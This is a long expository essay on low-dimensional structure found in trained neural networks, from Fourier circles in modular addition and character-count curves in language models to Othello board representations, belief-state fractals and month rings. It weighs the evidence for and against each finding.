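The score is highest, at 1, when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*. Adding *p* makes *k* full turns around the circle and ends at the same point, so taking the remainder requires no separate step.

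When p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities combine them into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1, the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, and the other four answers have negative scores.

With p = 113, neighbouring answers on the circle are only about 3.2° apart, so a wrong neighbour scores cos 3.2° ≈ 0.9985, about 0.0015 below the correct answer. Changing the frequency changes which wrong answers score closest to the correct one, but doesn't widen the gap. At frequency 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 steps from the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113.

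Adding the scores from several frequencies solves the problem. An answer 8 steps away scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, for a total of 0.008, while the correct answer totals 2. An answer 16 steps away totals 1.96 at those two frequencies, but frequency 52 then subtracts 0.65. With the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

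### How Nanda and colleagues found and tested it

Those five are the frequencies that Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased. They then applied a Fourier transform, which expresses any list of values as a sum of waves, to the vectors the network had learned for the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them significantly.

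In the layer of 512 neurons just before the output, the weights from the neurons to the answers depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The activations along these directions closely followed cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Individual neurons also specialised in single frequencies. For 433 of the 512, a formula using one frequency explained at least 85% of the variance, as one might expect if ReLU singles out the neurons' own axes.

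Interventions gave the strongest evidence. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the neurons' activity along the ten directions, the loss halved, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. When they removed only that activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly, while deleting other frequencies did not.

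This comes close to the screening-off condition for an effective theory. Ten coarse variables computed from 512 activations predict the answers, and adding the remaining detail makes the predictions slightly worse. However, the formulas are approximate, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency description well.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting points, used the same kind of solution with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies varied between networks, so the networks shared a type of basis but not a particular set of directions.

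### The same circles, a different algorithm

Later researchers kept the circles but revised the account of how networks combine them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply sines and cosines, which a transformer can do with attention. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, which requires only addition, and then works out the answer from the midpoint's direction. Its score for answer *c* is

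|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two inputs are. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the correct answer's score falls from 1 to 0.62, and its neighbours' scores fall from 0.62 to 0.39. If the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which carries no information about the sum. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. Using more frequencies helps because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

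Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. In the fixed-attention network, they isolated one circle at a time and compared the output scores with the Pizza and Clock formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

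McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures are versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, but each frequency can still narrow down the answer approximately. Frequency 14 gives high scores to answers spaced 8 apart, and frequency 35 to answers spaced 42 apart. Only the correct answer scores well at every frequency.

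They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 log n − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)) / (log(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus and the logarithms are natural. For n = 113, a 90% chance of a lead of at least 0.1 per frequency requires six frequencies. The number needed grows only with log *n*, and McCracken and colleagues found similar growth in trained networks.

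Their fits also changed the account of the first-layer neurons, nearly all of which add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* before ReLU, with no multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined the two networks Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In each network, two principal components explained over 99% of the pre-ReLU variance among first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. Plotted on those components, the points formed the same filled disc in both networks. After studying hundreds more networks, they concluded that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice.

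This finding is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' measurements, which they made after ReLU. But it means that locating a basis did not establish which algorithm the network used, since researchers who agreed on the circles still described the steps between them differently.

### Looking in the wrong basis

A Fourier transform can reveal a sparse pattern only if the researcher chooses the right version. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier studies of modular multiplication found strength at all frequencies because they used a transform suited to addition. That result had made the networks' method for multiplication seem less interpretable than their method for addition.

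Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, or 5, which matches 2 × 6 = 12 after subtracting 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* used a transform based on such exponents and found a sparse set of frequencies in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. So failing to find a simple pattern in one basis is weak evidence that a network has no simple basis.

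Spectral entropy can sometimes help, because measuring it requires no choice of basis. Truong and colleagues found that in their addition networks, spectral entropy fell as the match with Fourier waves improved, with an average correlation of −0.82. But entropy can collapse without such a match, as it did in their fully connected network.

### New compared with what?

Whether the circles count as new depends on the point of comparison, which could be the input encoding, the initial weights or the designer's specification.

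The input encoding represents each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 everywhere else. All pairs of distinct numbers are equally far apart, so the encoding doesn't place 5 any closer to 6 than to other numbers. The sine and cosine waves at all 56 frequencies, together with a constant, form another basis for the same 113-dimensional space (2 × 56 + 1 = 113), so a linear map can place the numbers on any of the circles. For single numbers, the only new structure is that the trained network keeps a few circles and drops the rest.

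The sum is new in a stronger sense, because no linear readout of the two inputs can produce cos w(a+b). Such a readout can only add a function of *a* to a function of *b*. The network has to compute cos w(a+b) itself, and the ten directions that Nanda and colleagues tested represent it.

The basis is partly new compared with the initial weights. Those weights are random and contain some of every frequency, whereas training leaves each neuron with only one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how this selection happens in a two-layer network. In each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves extends its lead exponentially until it is the only one left. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the final frequencies had no role during the first 1,400 passes through the data, while the network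 was memorising.

Training doesn't always produce this pattern in a neuron. Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a lone ReLU neuron has a positive probability of shutting down during training with its weights spread evenly over all frequencies. In another case, the neuron stays active but memorises a single sum. A single neuron can't learn the whole table, so neither case contradicts the findings in larger networks, but both show that gradient descent on this task doesn't by itself guarantee a Fourier basis.

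The designer didn't specify circles. The loss rewarded only correct answers, and without regularisation Nanda and colleagues' networks never moved beyond memorisation. The basis is new by this standard. But the designer did choose a task with the symmetry of a circle, and Truong and colleagues cite a proof that a learning method with no neural network arrives at the same Fourier features. The basis therefore depends more on modular addition than on neural networks, and someone who knew the mathematics could have predicted it before training.

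## Which low-dimensional structures have been found in trained networks?

Modular addition can be represented as rotation around a circle, so researchers knew what to look for once they had seen the first periodic pattern. Other tasks give fewer hints, but researchers have also found compact structures in networks that wrap text, add ordinary numbers, follow the moves of a board game, predict the output of an artificial random source and classify photographs. It has been harder to show that a network relies on such a structure and little else.

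### Counting characters in a line

Lines in old emails, source code and many other documents wrap at a fixed width. To continue such a document, a language model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths, so it can't see the margin as a person can. In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. When the next word is "tin", which fits, the model predicts the word.

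Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early-layer activations for each count of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along one twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of the variance among them. Probes trained to read the count typically miss by about five characters, so the model represents it only approximately.

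Six dimensions are a compromise between 150, which would give each count its own perpendicular direction, and one, which would leave neighbouring counts too close to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous activations. The curve also ripples, and Gurnee and colleagues got similar ripples by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled the rest. So the ripples come from packing many ordered values into few dimensions and are not specific to line breaks.

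To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers deleted its directions from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. Without changing the text, they also replaced the six-dimensional position for 42 characters with the position for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The model also operates directly on the curve, which Krakauer and colleagues consider the strongest evidence of emergence through compression. Line widths lie on a second curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation, and the best matches are close to 1, the value for identical directions, after it. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line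 break when the current line is almost full. This would not work if counts lay on a straight line, because the product of a count and a width keeps growing and doesn't peak where the two nearly match.

One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. It then represents the remaining space and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a true line break above another token 91% of the time.

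Gurnee and colleagues used their account to find inputs that disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with the strongest effects were mostly code symbols and delimiters.

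They did not work out how the model settles on one width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words of several tokens. The count is a compact variable, but the model needs a fairly complicated calculation to produce it. Five attention heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight piece, the pieces add up to a curve, and heads in the next layer refine it.

### Training towards an ideal helix

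Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, looked for the same structure in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found a simpler curve, close to a helix, and three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the average activations. Deleting those directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random directions had little effect.

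They then trained two small add-ons to the model's weights. One learned from correct line breaks in the usual way. The other was trained only to pull the activations for each count towards the matching point on an ideal helix, without using any correct answers. Finally, they transplanted the helix part of each trained model's activations into the original model.

| Model | Variance that an ideal helix explains | Average line-break error, in characters | Error of the original model with this helix transplanted |
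|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 13.5 | not applicable |
| Trained on line breaks | 73% | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| Trained on the helix only | 93% | 7.3 | 12.9 |

Training on the helix alone removed almost half of the error, which is good evidence that the helix is related to the task. But the model with the neatest helix was not the most accurate, and the most accurate model's helix was hardly neater than the original. Transplanting the helix had almost no effect, so most of the improvement must lie outside its three directions, even when training targeted only those directions. Todd and colleagues could recover much of the improvement by transplanting a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or activations from later layers.

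The helix does not meet the standard of screening off. The deletions show that the model needs these three directions, but the transplants show that other variables also help determine where a line ends, so a description in terms of the helix alone would be incomplete.

### Helices and heuristics in addition

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, so a circle alone can't represent its numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models use a helix made of several circles and a straight line. On a circle with a period of 10, 36 is at 216° and 27 is at 252°. The angles add up to 468°, or 108° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number that ends in 3. The straight part represents the rough size of the sum, which distinguishes 63 from 53 and 73.

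At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum fitted the activations at the last token better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark transplanted activations between prompts and found that layers 14 to 18 build this helix and that layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert it into an answer. They concluded that all three models they studied use the Clock, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described for modular addition. The evidence does not establish this, because a helix for the sum shows only that a model has computed the sum, and the Pizza procedure also produces a result that depends on the sum's angle.

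Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), examined individual neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", in which a small set of neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and promote the matching answers. For 36 + 27, one neuron might respond to sums between 60 and 70 and another to sums ending in 3. Neither determines the answer alone, but together they favour 63. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by type of heuristic and found that an unordered combination of these types explains most of the models' accuracy.

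The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 could get its signal from the period-10 circle, and one that responds to sums in the sixties could get it from the straight part or a circle with a long period. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises other findings consistent with this. In one, a model used low frequencies for the size of an answer and high frequencies for its remainder. In another, separate groups of components handled the units, tens and hundreds digits.

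However, some heuristics depend on the operands rather than the sum, and the accounts make different predictions about these. Suppose a researcher runs the prompt 41 + 30 and replaces only its sum helix with the one for 63. If the answer depends only on the sum helix, the model should answer 63 as confidently as it does for 36 + 27. If later neurons also respond directly to 41 and 30, some of them will still promote 71.

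Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested the geometry more strictly, although they mention the heuristics account only as a competitor and do not try to reconcile the two. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. For each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, they asked four questions:

1. Can a probe find the quantity in the activations?
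2. Do the activations form a definite shape?
3. Does the shape belong to that quantity or to a related one?
4. Does deleting the shape's directions affect the answer?

The third question matters because arithmetic quantities depend on each other. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines the answer's last digit, so a probe for that digit might only be detecting the 21. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed related quantities from the activations and refitted the shapes.

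In all 338 of the clearest comparisons, the best shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. The plain helix is a special case of the ribbon, so these results refine the helix description rather than refute it. But only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and data preparation passed all four tests. In 81% of the combinations, the shape seemed to come from a related quantity.

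The figure of 46 understates how common the geometry is. The last digit of a product always depends on the product of the last digits, so it would fail the third test even in a model that computed it perfectly. Failing that test is also weak evidence of whether the model uses a shape, since deleting a shape's directions had a noticeable effect in 41% of the cases where the shape belonged to the quantity and in 42% of the others.

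When Kumar and colleagues removed a shape, which takes up at most five dimensions, accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Removing everything the probe had found for that quantity, typically nine dimensions, lowered it by 12.6 points. They removed one quantity at a time at a single token, so the model could still use other quantities and other routes. Even so, no single shape came close to accounting for the whole calculation.

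The best evidence for a reusable part comes from Feucht and colleagues (2026). They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition, both for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. To find the month nine months after June, the model apparently computes 6 + 9 = 15 and then converts 15 into March. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes this work and partly checks it with a method that needs much less computation, ranking neurons by their estimated influence on the answer. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

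This reuse is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by generalisation, but it is imperfect. Todd and colleagues found that the same model answers every month question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions when sums go up to 96. Training that only sharpened the circles for the two inputs raised the latter figure to 73.3%, about the same as ordinary training on correct answers. Transplanting the sharper circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. *Close enough?* cites a finding that a model's accuracy in arithmetic can be predicted from how closely its output representation follows sine waves, but the transplant result suggests that neat waves may accompany accurate calculation without being enough to produce it.

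### The Othello board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from random legal games. They gave the network neither a board nor the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. It did nearly as well on games that began with a first move they had left out of training, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

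The board position is a coarse-graining of a game's history, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. The position and the player to move are enough to determine the legal moves. Once a game is well under way, the position also takes fewer bits to record than the history. Forty moves take up to 236 bits, at about 5.9 bits per move for a choice among 60 squares, while a board of 64 squares that are each black, white or empty takes about 101 bits.

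Kenneth Li and colleagues first looked for the board with linear probes, which did poorly. Small neural networks used as nonlinear probes identified the contents of the squares with an error of under 2%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained the difference. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, while the earlier probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. Linear probes trained to classify discs by player were over 99% accurate in the later layers. The board's representation is less compact than the character count's. Each square has three possible contents and so needs two directions, which means the whole board may take up 128 of the layer's 512 dimensions.

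Both groups tested whether the network uses this board. Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of wrong moves from more than 2.5 to about 0.1. They worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have learned the right moves from examples. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results just by adding a direction to the activations.

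Two methods of editing the network's representation of the Othello board changed its predictions in the specific way that the rules require, which is more than most work on language models has achieved. Krakauer and colleagues therefore undersell these experiments when they write that there was "only weak evidence" that the representation was causally responsible for predicting legal moves. Their criticism is fairer if it concerns ordinary play, because an edit can show that the network responds to the represented board without showing that every prediction depends on it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, near the end of a game, the network often arrived at legal moves in a layer before the one where it finished computing the board, which suggests that it can also predict moves without the complete board.

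A better objection is that the network's procedure for computing the board isn't short. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), jylin04 and colleagues found many neurons that follow separate local rules. One such rule might use the latest move and the contents of two or three nearby squares to update a few discs. The rule in a human rulebook is the same for every square and direction, but the network seems to have many partial copies of it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure.

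The Othello network may therefore have a new basis without a short rule for computing it, possibly because its depth is fixed. A person can update a board move by move, but an eight-layer network has to work out the position after 50 moves in eight steps. It may need a long list of rules that it can apply in parallel, just as an observer with little computing time needs a catalogue of gliders.

Training data also matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether Othello networks treat two move histories alike when they lead to the same position. A network trained on random games mostly did, but one trained on championship games did not, although nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Its predictions still depended on the history where the position alone should have determined them.

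### Shapes predicted from the data source

In the counting and arithmetic experiments, researchers usually found a shape first and then explained it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) instead chose an artificial source of text, calculated what shape an ideal predictor's knowledge would have, and then looked for that shape in a trained network.

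A simple source shows how the calculation works. Suppose it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle for ever. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can't see the source's hidden state, but can keep track of how probable each state is. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. After a symbol *x*, the updated probability of state *j* is

new P(j) ∝ Σᵢ P(i) × P(emit x and move to j | i).

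At first, each state has probability 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it came from the state that always emits 1 or, with half that probability, from the random state. So the source is now in the random state with probability 2/3 and in the state that always emits 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 rules out the state that always emits 0, so that 1 was the random digit and the next symbol must be 0.

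With three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Belief states coarse-grain histories, because all histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for what comes next. For one source that Shai and colleagues used, the reachable beliefs form a fractal of triangles within triangles. They trained a small transformer to predict the source's next symbol and fitted a linear map from its activations to the calculated beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which was absent at the start of training and became clearer during training.

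The theory's less obvious prediction was that a network would keep two beliefs separate if they gave the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. A network that tracked only what it needed for its next prediction could merge them. With a second source that had such beliefs, Shai and colleagues found that the network did keep them separate, though the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this.

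Predicting a shape in advance strengthens the evidence because it leaves less room for luck. Suppose a researcher would find a given shape with 90% probability if the network used it and 5% if it did not. Finding the one shape named in advance then multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 18. But a researcher who tries 20 shapes, each with an independent 5% chance of fitting by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one even if the network uses none. Finding at least one then multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. A detailed fractal is also much less likely to fit by accident than a circle or a smooth curve.

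The prediction doesn't specify the linear map, which researchers fit after training. In a layer with many dimensions, the map has many adjustable numbers, so it might be able to reconstruct the beliefs even from a network that merely stored the last few symbols. The absence of the fractal at the start of training counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it. Shai and colleagues also read beliefs from the activations without editing them, so their experiment is weaker evidence than the Othello work that the network uses what it represents.

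Attention processes earlier symbols in parallel, so a single layer can't perform the exact belief update, which goes through them one at a time. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations to allow for this limit. They used the new equations to predict a one-layer network's attention pattern and the distorted shape of its representations, and trained networks matched both predictions. An alternative theory would now have to explain the distortion as well as the fractal.

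The method requires knowing the hidden states of the source that generates the data. Nobody can list these states for ordinary English, so nobody can calculate the belief geometry that a large language model should have. The method may work for small, well-defined parts of language, but the main experiments have used artificial sources with a few states.

### Thirty directions in a vision network

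Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found low-dimensional structure in weights rather than activations. They mostly studied scattering networks, which are image classifiers that detect edges and textures with fixed filters and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

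Each neuron's incoming weights can be treated as a point, so a layer of neurons forms a cloud whose covariance describes how far it stretches in each direction. In a network with layers 128 neurons wide, Guth and colleagues projected the weights onto only about 30 of these directions, and the network classified images as well as before. The weights in the other directions looked like the random weights from the start of training.

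The activations in the same networks were not low-dimensional. Their variance fell slowly from one direction to the next, with no clear cutoff. Each layer's weights reduce its input to a few directions, but the nonlinear step then spreads the result over many again, so measuring only the activations could miss the bottleneck.

Guth and colleagues then replaced all the trained neurons in a seven-layer network with new ones drawn at random from distributions with the same covariances, rotating each new layer to fit the one before it. The widest trained network was 92% accurate. Its random replacement reached 85%, or 89% after they retrained the final classifier. In this setting, the covariances nearly determine how the network behaves, because very different sets of neurons with the same covariances behave almost alike.

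Training stretched each cloud along a few directions and left the neurons' relative positions nearly unchanged, so one could largely recover the random starting weights from the trained ones. The useful information was in the shape of the cloud, and no particular neuron had to represent a particular feature.

The random replacements' 85% accuracy doesn't by itself prove that the network needs learned structure. Most comparable methods that learn no features score below 83%, but one reached 90%. Much of the bottleneck also came from the images rather than the class labels. Guth and colleagues could approximate the important directions, especially in early layers, from the main directions of variation in each layer's input. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) similarly found that networks trained on different sets of natural images learn similar directions, well beyond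 the first few layers.

The replacement method works only in wide networks, depends on the fixed filters, and failed at practical widths on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied image collection. Neurons in networks trained on ImageNet sometimes specialise in recognisable things, and a single cloud can't describe them. Nobody has explained how wide a network must be for a given task before its individual neurons stop mattering.

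Guth and Ménard also produced the result on weight spectra that Krakauer and colleagues found more persuasive than double descent itself. Krakauer and colleagues report that the covariance spectrum of the weights changes from exponential to scale-free at the peak of the test error. For example, in an exponential spectrum where variance halves every five directions, the hundredth direction has about a millionth of the variance of the first, whereas in a scale-free spectrum where variance falls in inverse proportion to rank, it has 1% of the variance of the first. Krakauer and colleagues cited the result in 2025 as work in preparation, and it appears to be unpublished as of December 2026.

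*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives, for two simple types of network, a relation between the spectrum of the trained weights and how test error falls with more data. This makes a general link between spectrum and test error plausible, but it doesn't establish that the spectrum of a vision network changes at the double-descent peak.

The reported change is also hard to interpret as evidence of compression. Unlike an exponential spectrum, a scale-free spectrum has no natural cut-off after which the remaining directions hardly matter. If a network becomes scale-free as it begins to generalise better, its weights may be using more directions. The networks in the rainbow study classified images well with an exponential spectrum over the directions that mattered. The two results could be compatible, since they may concern different networks or training conditions,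 but checking this would require the unpublished measurements.

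## Can the same signs appear without learned structure?

Language models represent the twelve months as a ring, in calendar order. So does a much simpler method that counts how often pairs of words appear near each other in Wikipedia and compresses the table of counts. A ring is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about the calendar. Untrained networks, networks trained on random labels and learners that aren't neural networks can also show apparent signs of structure, and each case needs its own control.

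### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the ring to word statistics. They start with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Let P_ij be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and let P_i and P_j be the words' separate probabilities. A table M records how far each pair departs from chance:

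M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry is zero if the two words are independent and positive if they appear together more often than they would if independent. Common embedding methods approximately reduce this table to its strongest eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector (a list of numbers) by the table only rescales it, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of |λ|.

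In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, counting December and January as neighbours. Write c(a) for the entry of two months that are *a* steps apart, and number the months from 0 to 11. Now take a wave that completes *k* cycles a year, with the value cos(2πkj/12) for month *j*. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, for month *i*,

Σₐ c(a) cos(2πk(i + a)/12) = [Σₐ c(a) cos(2πka/12)] × cos(2πki/12),

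where the sum covers all twelve steps around the year. Expanding the left side also produces sine terms, but they cancel because c(a) is the same for *a* months ahead and *a* months behind. The bracket is the same for every month, so the table has only rescaled the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. With k = 1, the pair gives month *i* coordinates proportional to cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which place the months on a circle.

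For example, suppose c(a) is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalue is 1.98 for the yearly wave, 0.98 for the twice-yearly wave and 0.61 for the three-times-yearly wave. The constant wave, k = 0, moves all the months together and doesn't affect the shape. The months form a circle in the two strongest remaining directions, and the next pair bends the circle out of its plane.

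Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues calculated both shapes from word statistics and found close matches in Wikipedia embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The embedding curve for years has kinks around the two world wars. So many articles discuss these wars that the word statistics no longer depend only on how far apart two years are.

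### Deleting the months' own statistics

The ring doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the table to the value for independent words, then compressed the table for 25,000 words into 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They describe this test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they made the change in the table and did not retrain a language model.

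The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but a table with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words was not. Deleting the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 numbers, and the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, so the deletion hardly matters in a large vocabulary. Compression also helps, because embeddings with fewer dimensions than words have to rely on patterns that many words share, whereas embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the deleted entries.

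Can a shape inherited from the data still be a coarse-graining? Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the deletion test suggests that it can. They assume that, once we know the time of year, seasonal words occur independently of each other:

P(i and j) = average over the year of P(i | time) × P(j | time).

This is a form of screening off. The season summarises the information one word provides about another, so it is a useful coarse variable for the text, and an embedding that encodes the season coarse-grains the text.

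That doesn't make the season a coarse variable of the network's own processing. Embeddings are a stored list of vectors, and a list can hold twelve points on a circle even if the network's processing never moves around that circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined a similar case, the weekdays, by measuring how sensitive a model was to changes in its activations and where its activations fell. It found little evidence that the arcs between the seven days represent anything, and concluded that the geometry is better described as seven separate spokes than as a ring. Seven categories can still be a coarse-graining, but they don't offer the interpolation that Krakauer and colleagues value in manifolds.

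The best reply to the data account is evidence of structure that word counts can't supply. No word in an ordinary document states how many characters the current line contains, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compute its position on the character-count curve, even if similar mathematics explains the curve's ripples. In a smaller example from Gemma, the embedding of "may" lies off the circle of months because the word is also a verb. When a prompt makes clear that "may" names a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, which can't happen with a fixed vector for each word.

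### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers often score the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary automatically. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it, and a judge model then uses the explanation to identify passages whose active tokens are marked correctly. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

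In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies from before training and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

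A random network can produce explainable features because it preserves some of the structure of its input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where *z* is a list of mostly zero coefficients and D contains the corresponding directions. A layer of random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few coefficients stay active. If one coefficient stands for the word "river", an autoencoder can find a feature for "river" after the random layer, and a judge can easily recognise it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They left open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

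A different measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely. A feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, where most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy doesn't establish that a feature is abstract, since the noise control had it as well, but high entropy together with a good explanation is better evidence than the explanation alone.

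Heap and colleagues say their result does not rule out that autoencoders find more in trained transformers than in random ones. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and work on one-layer transformers in which the automatic scores did distinguish the two.

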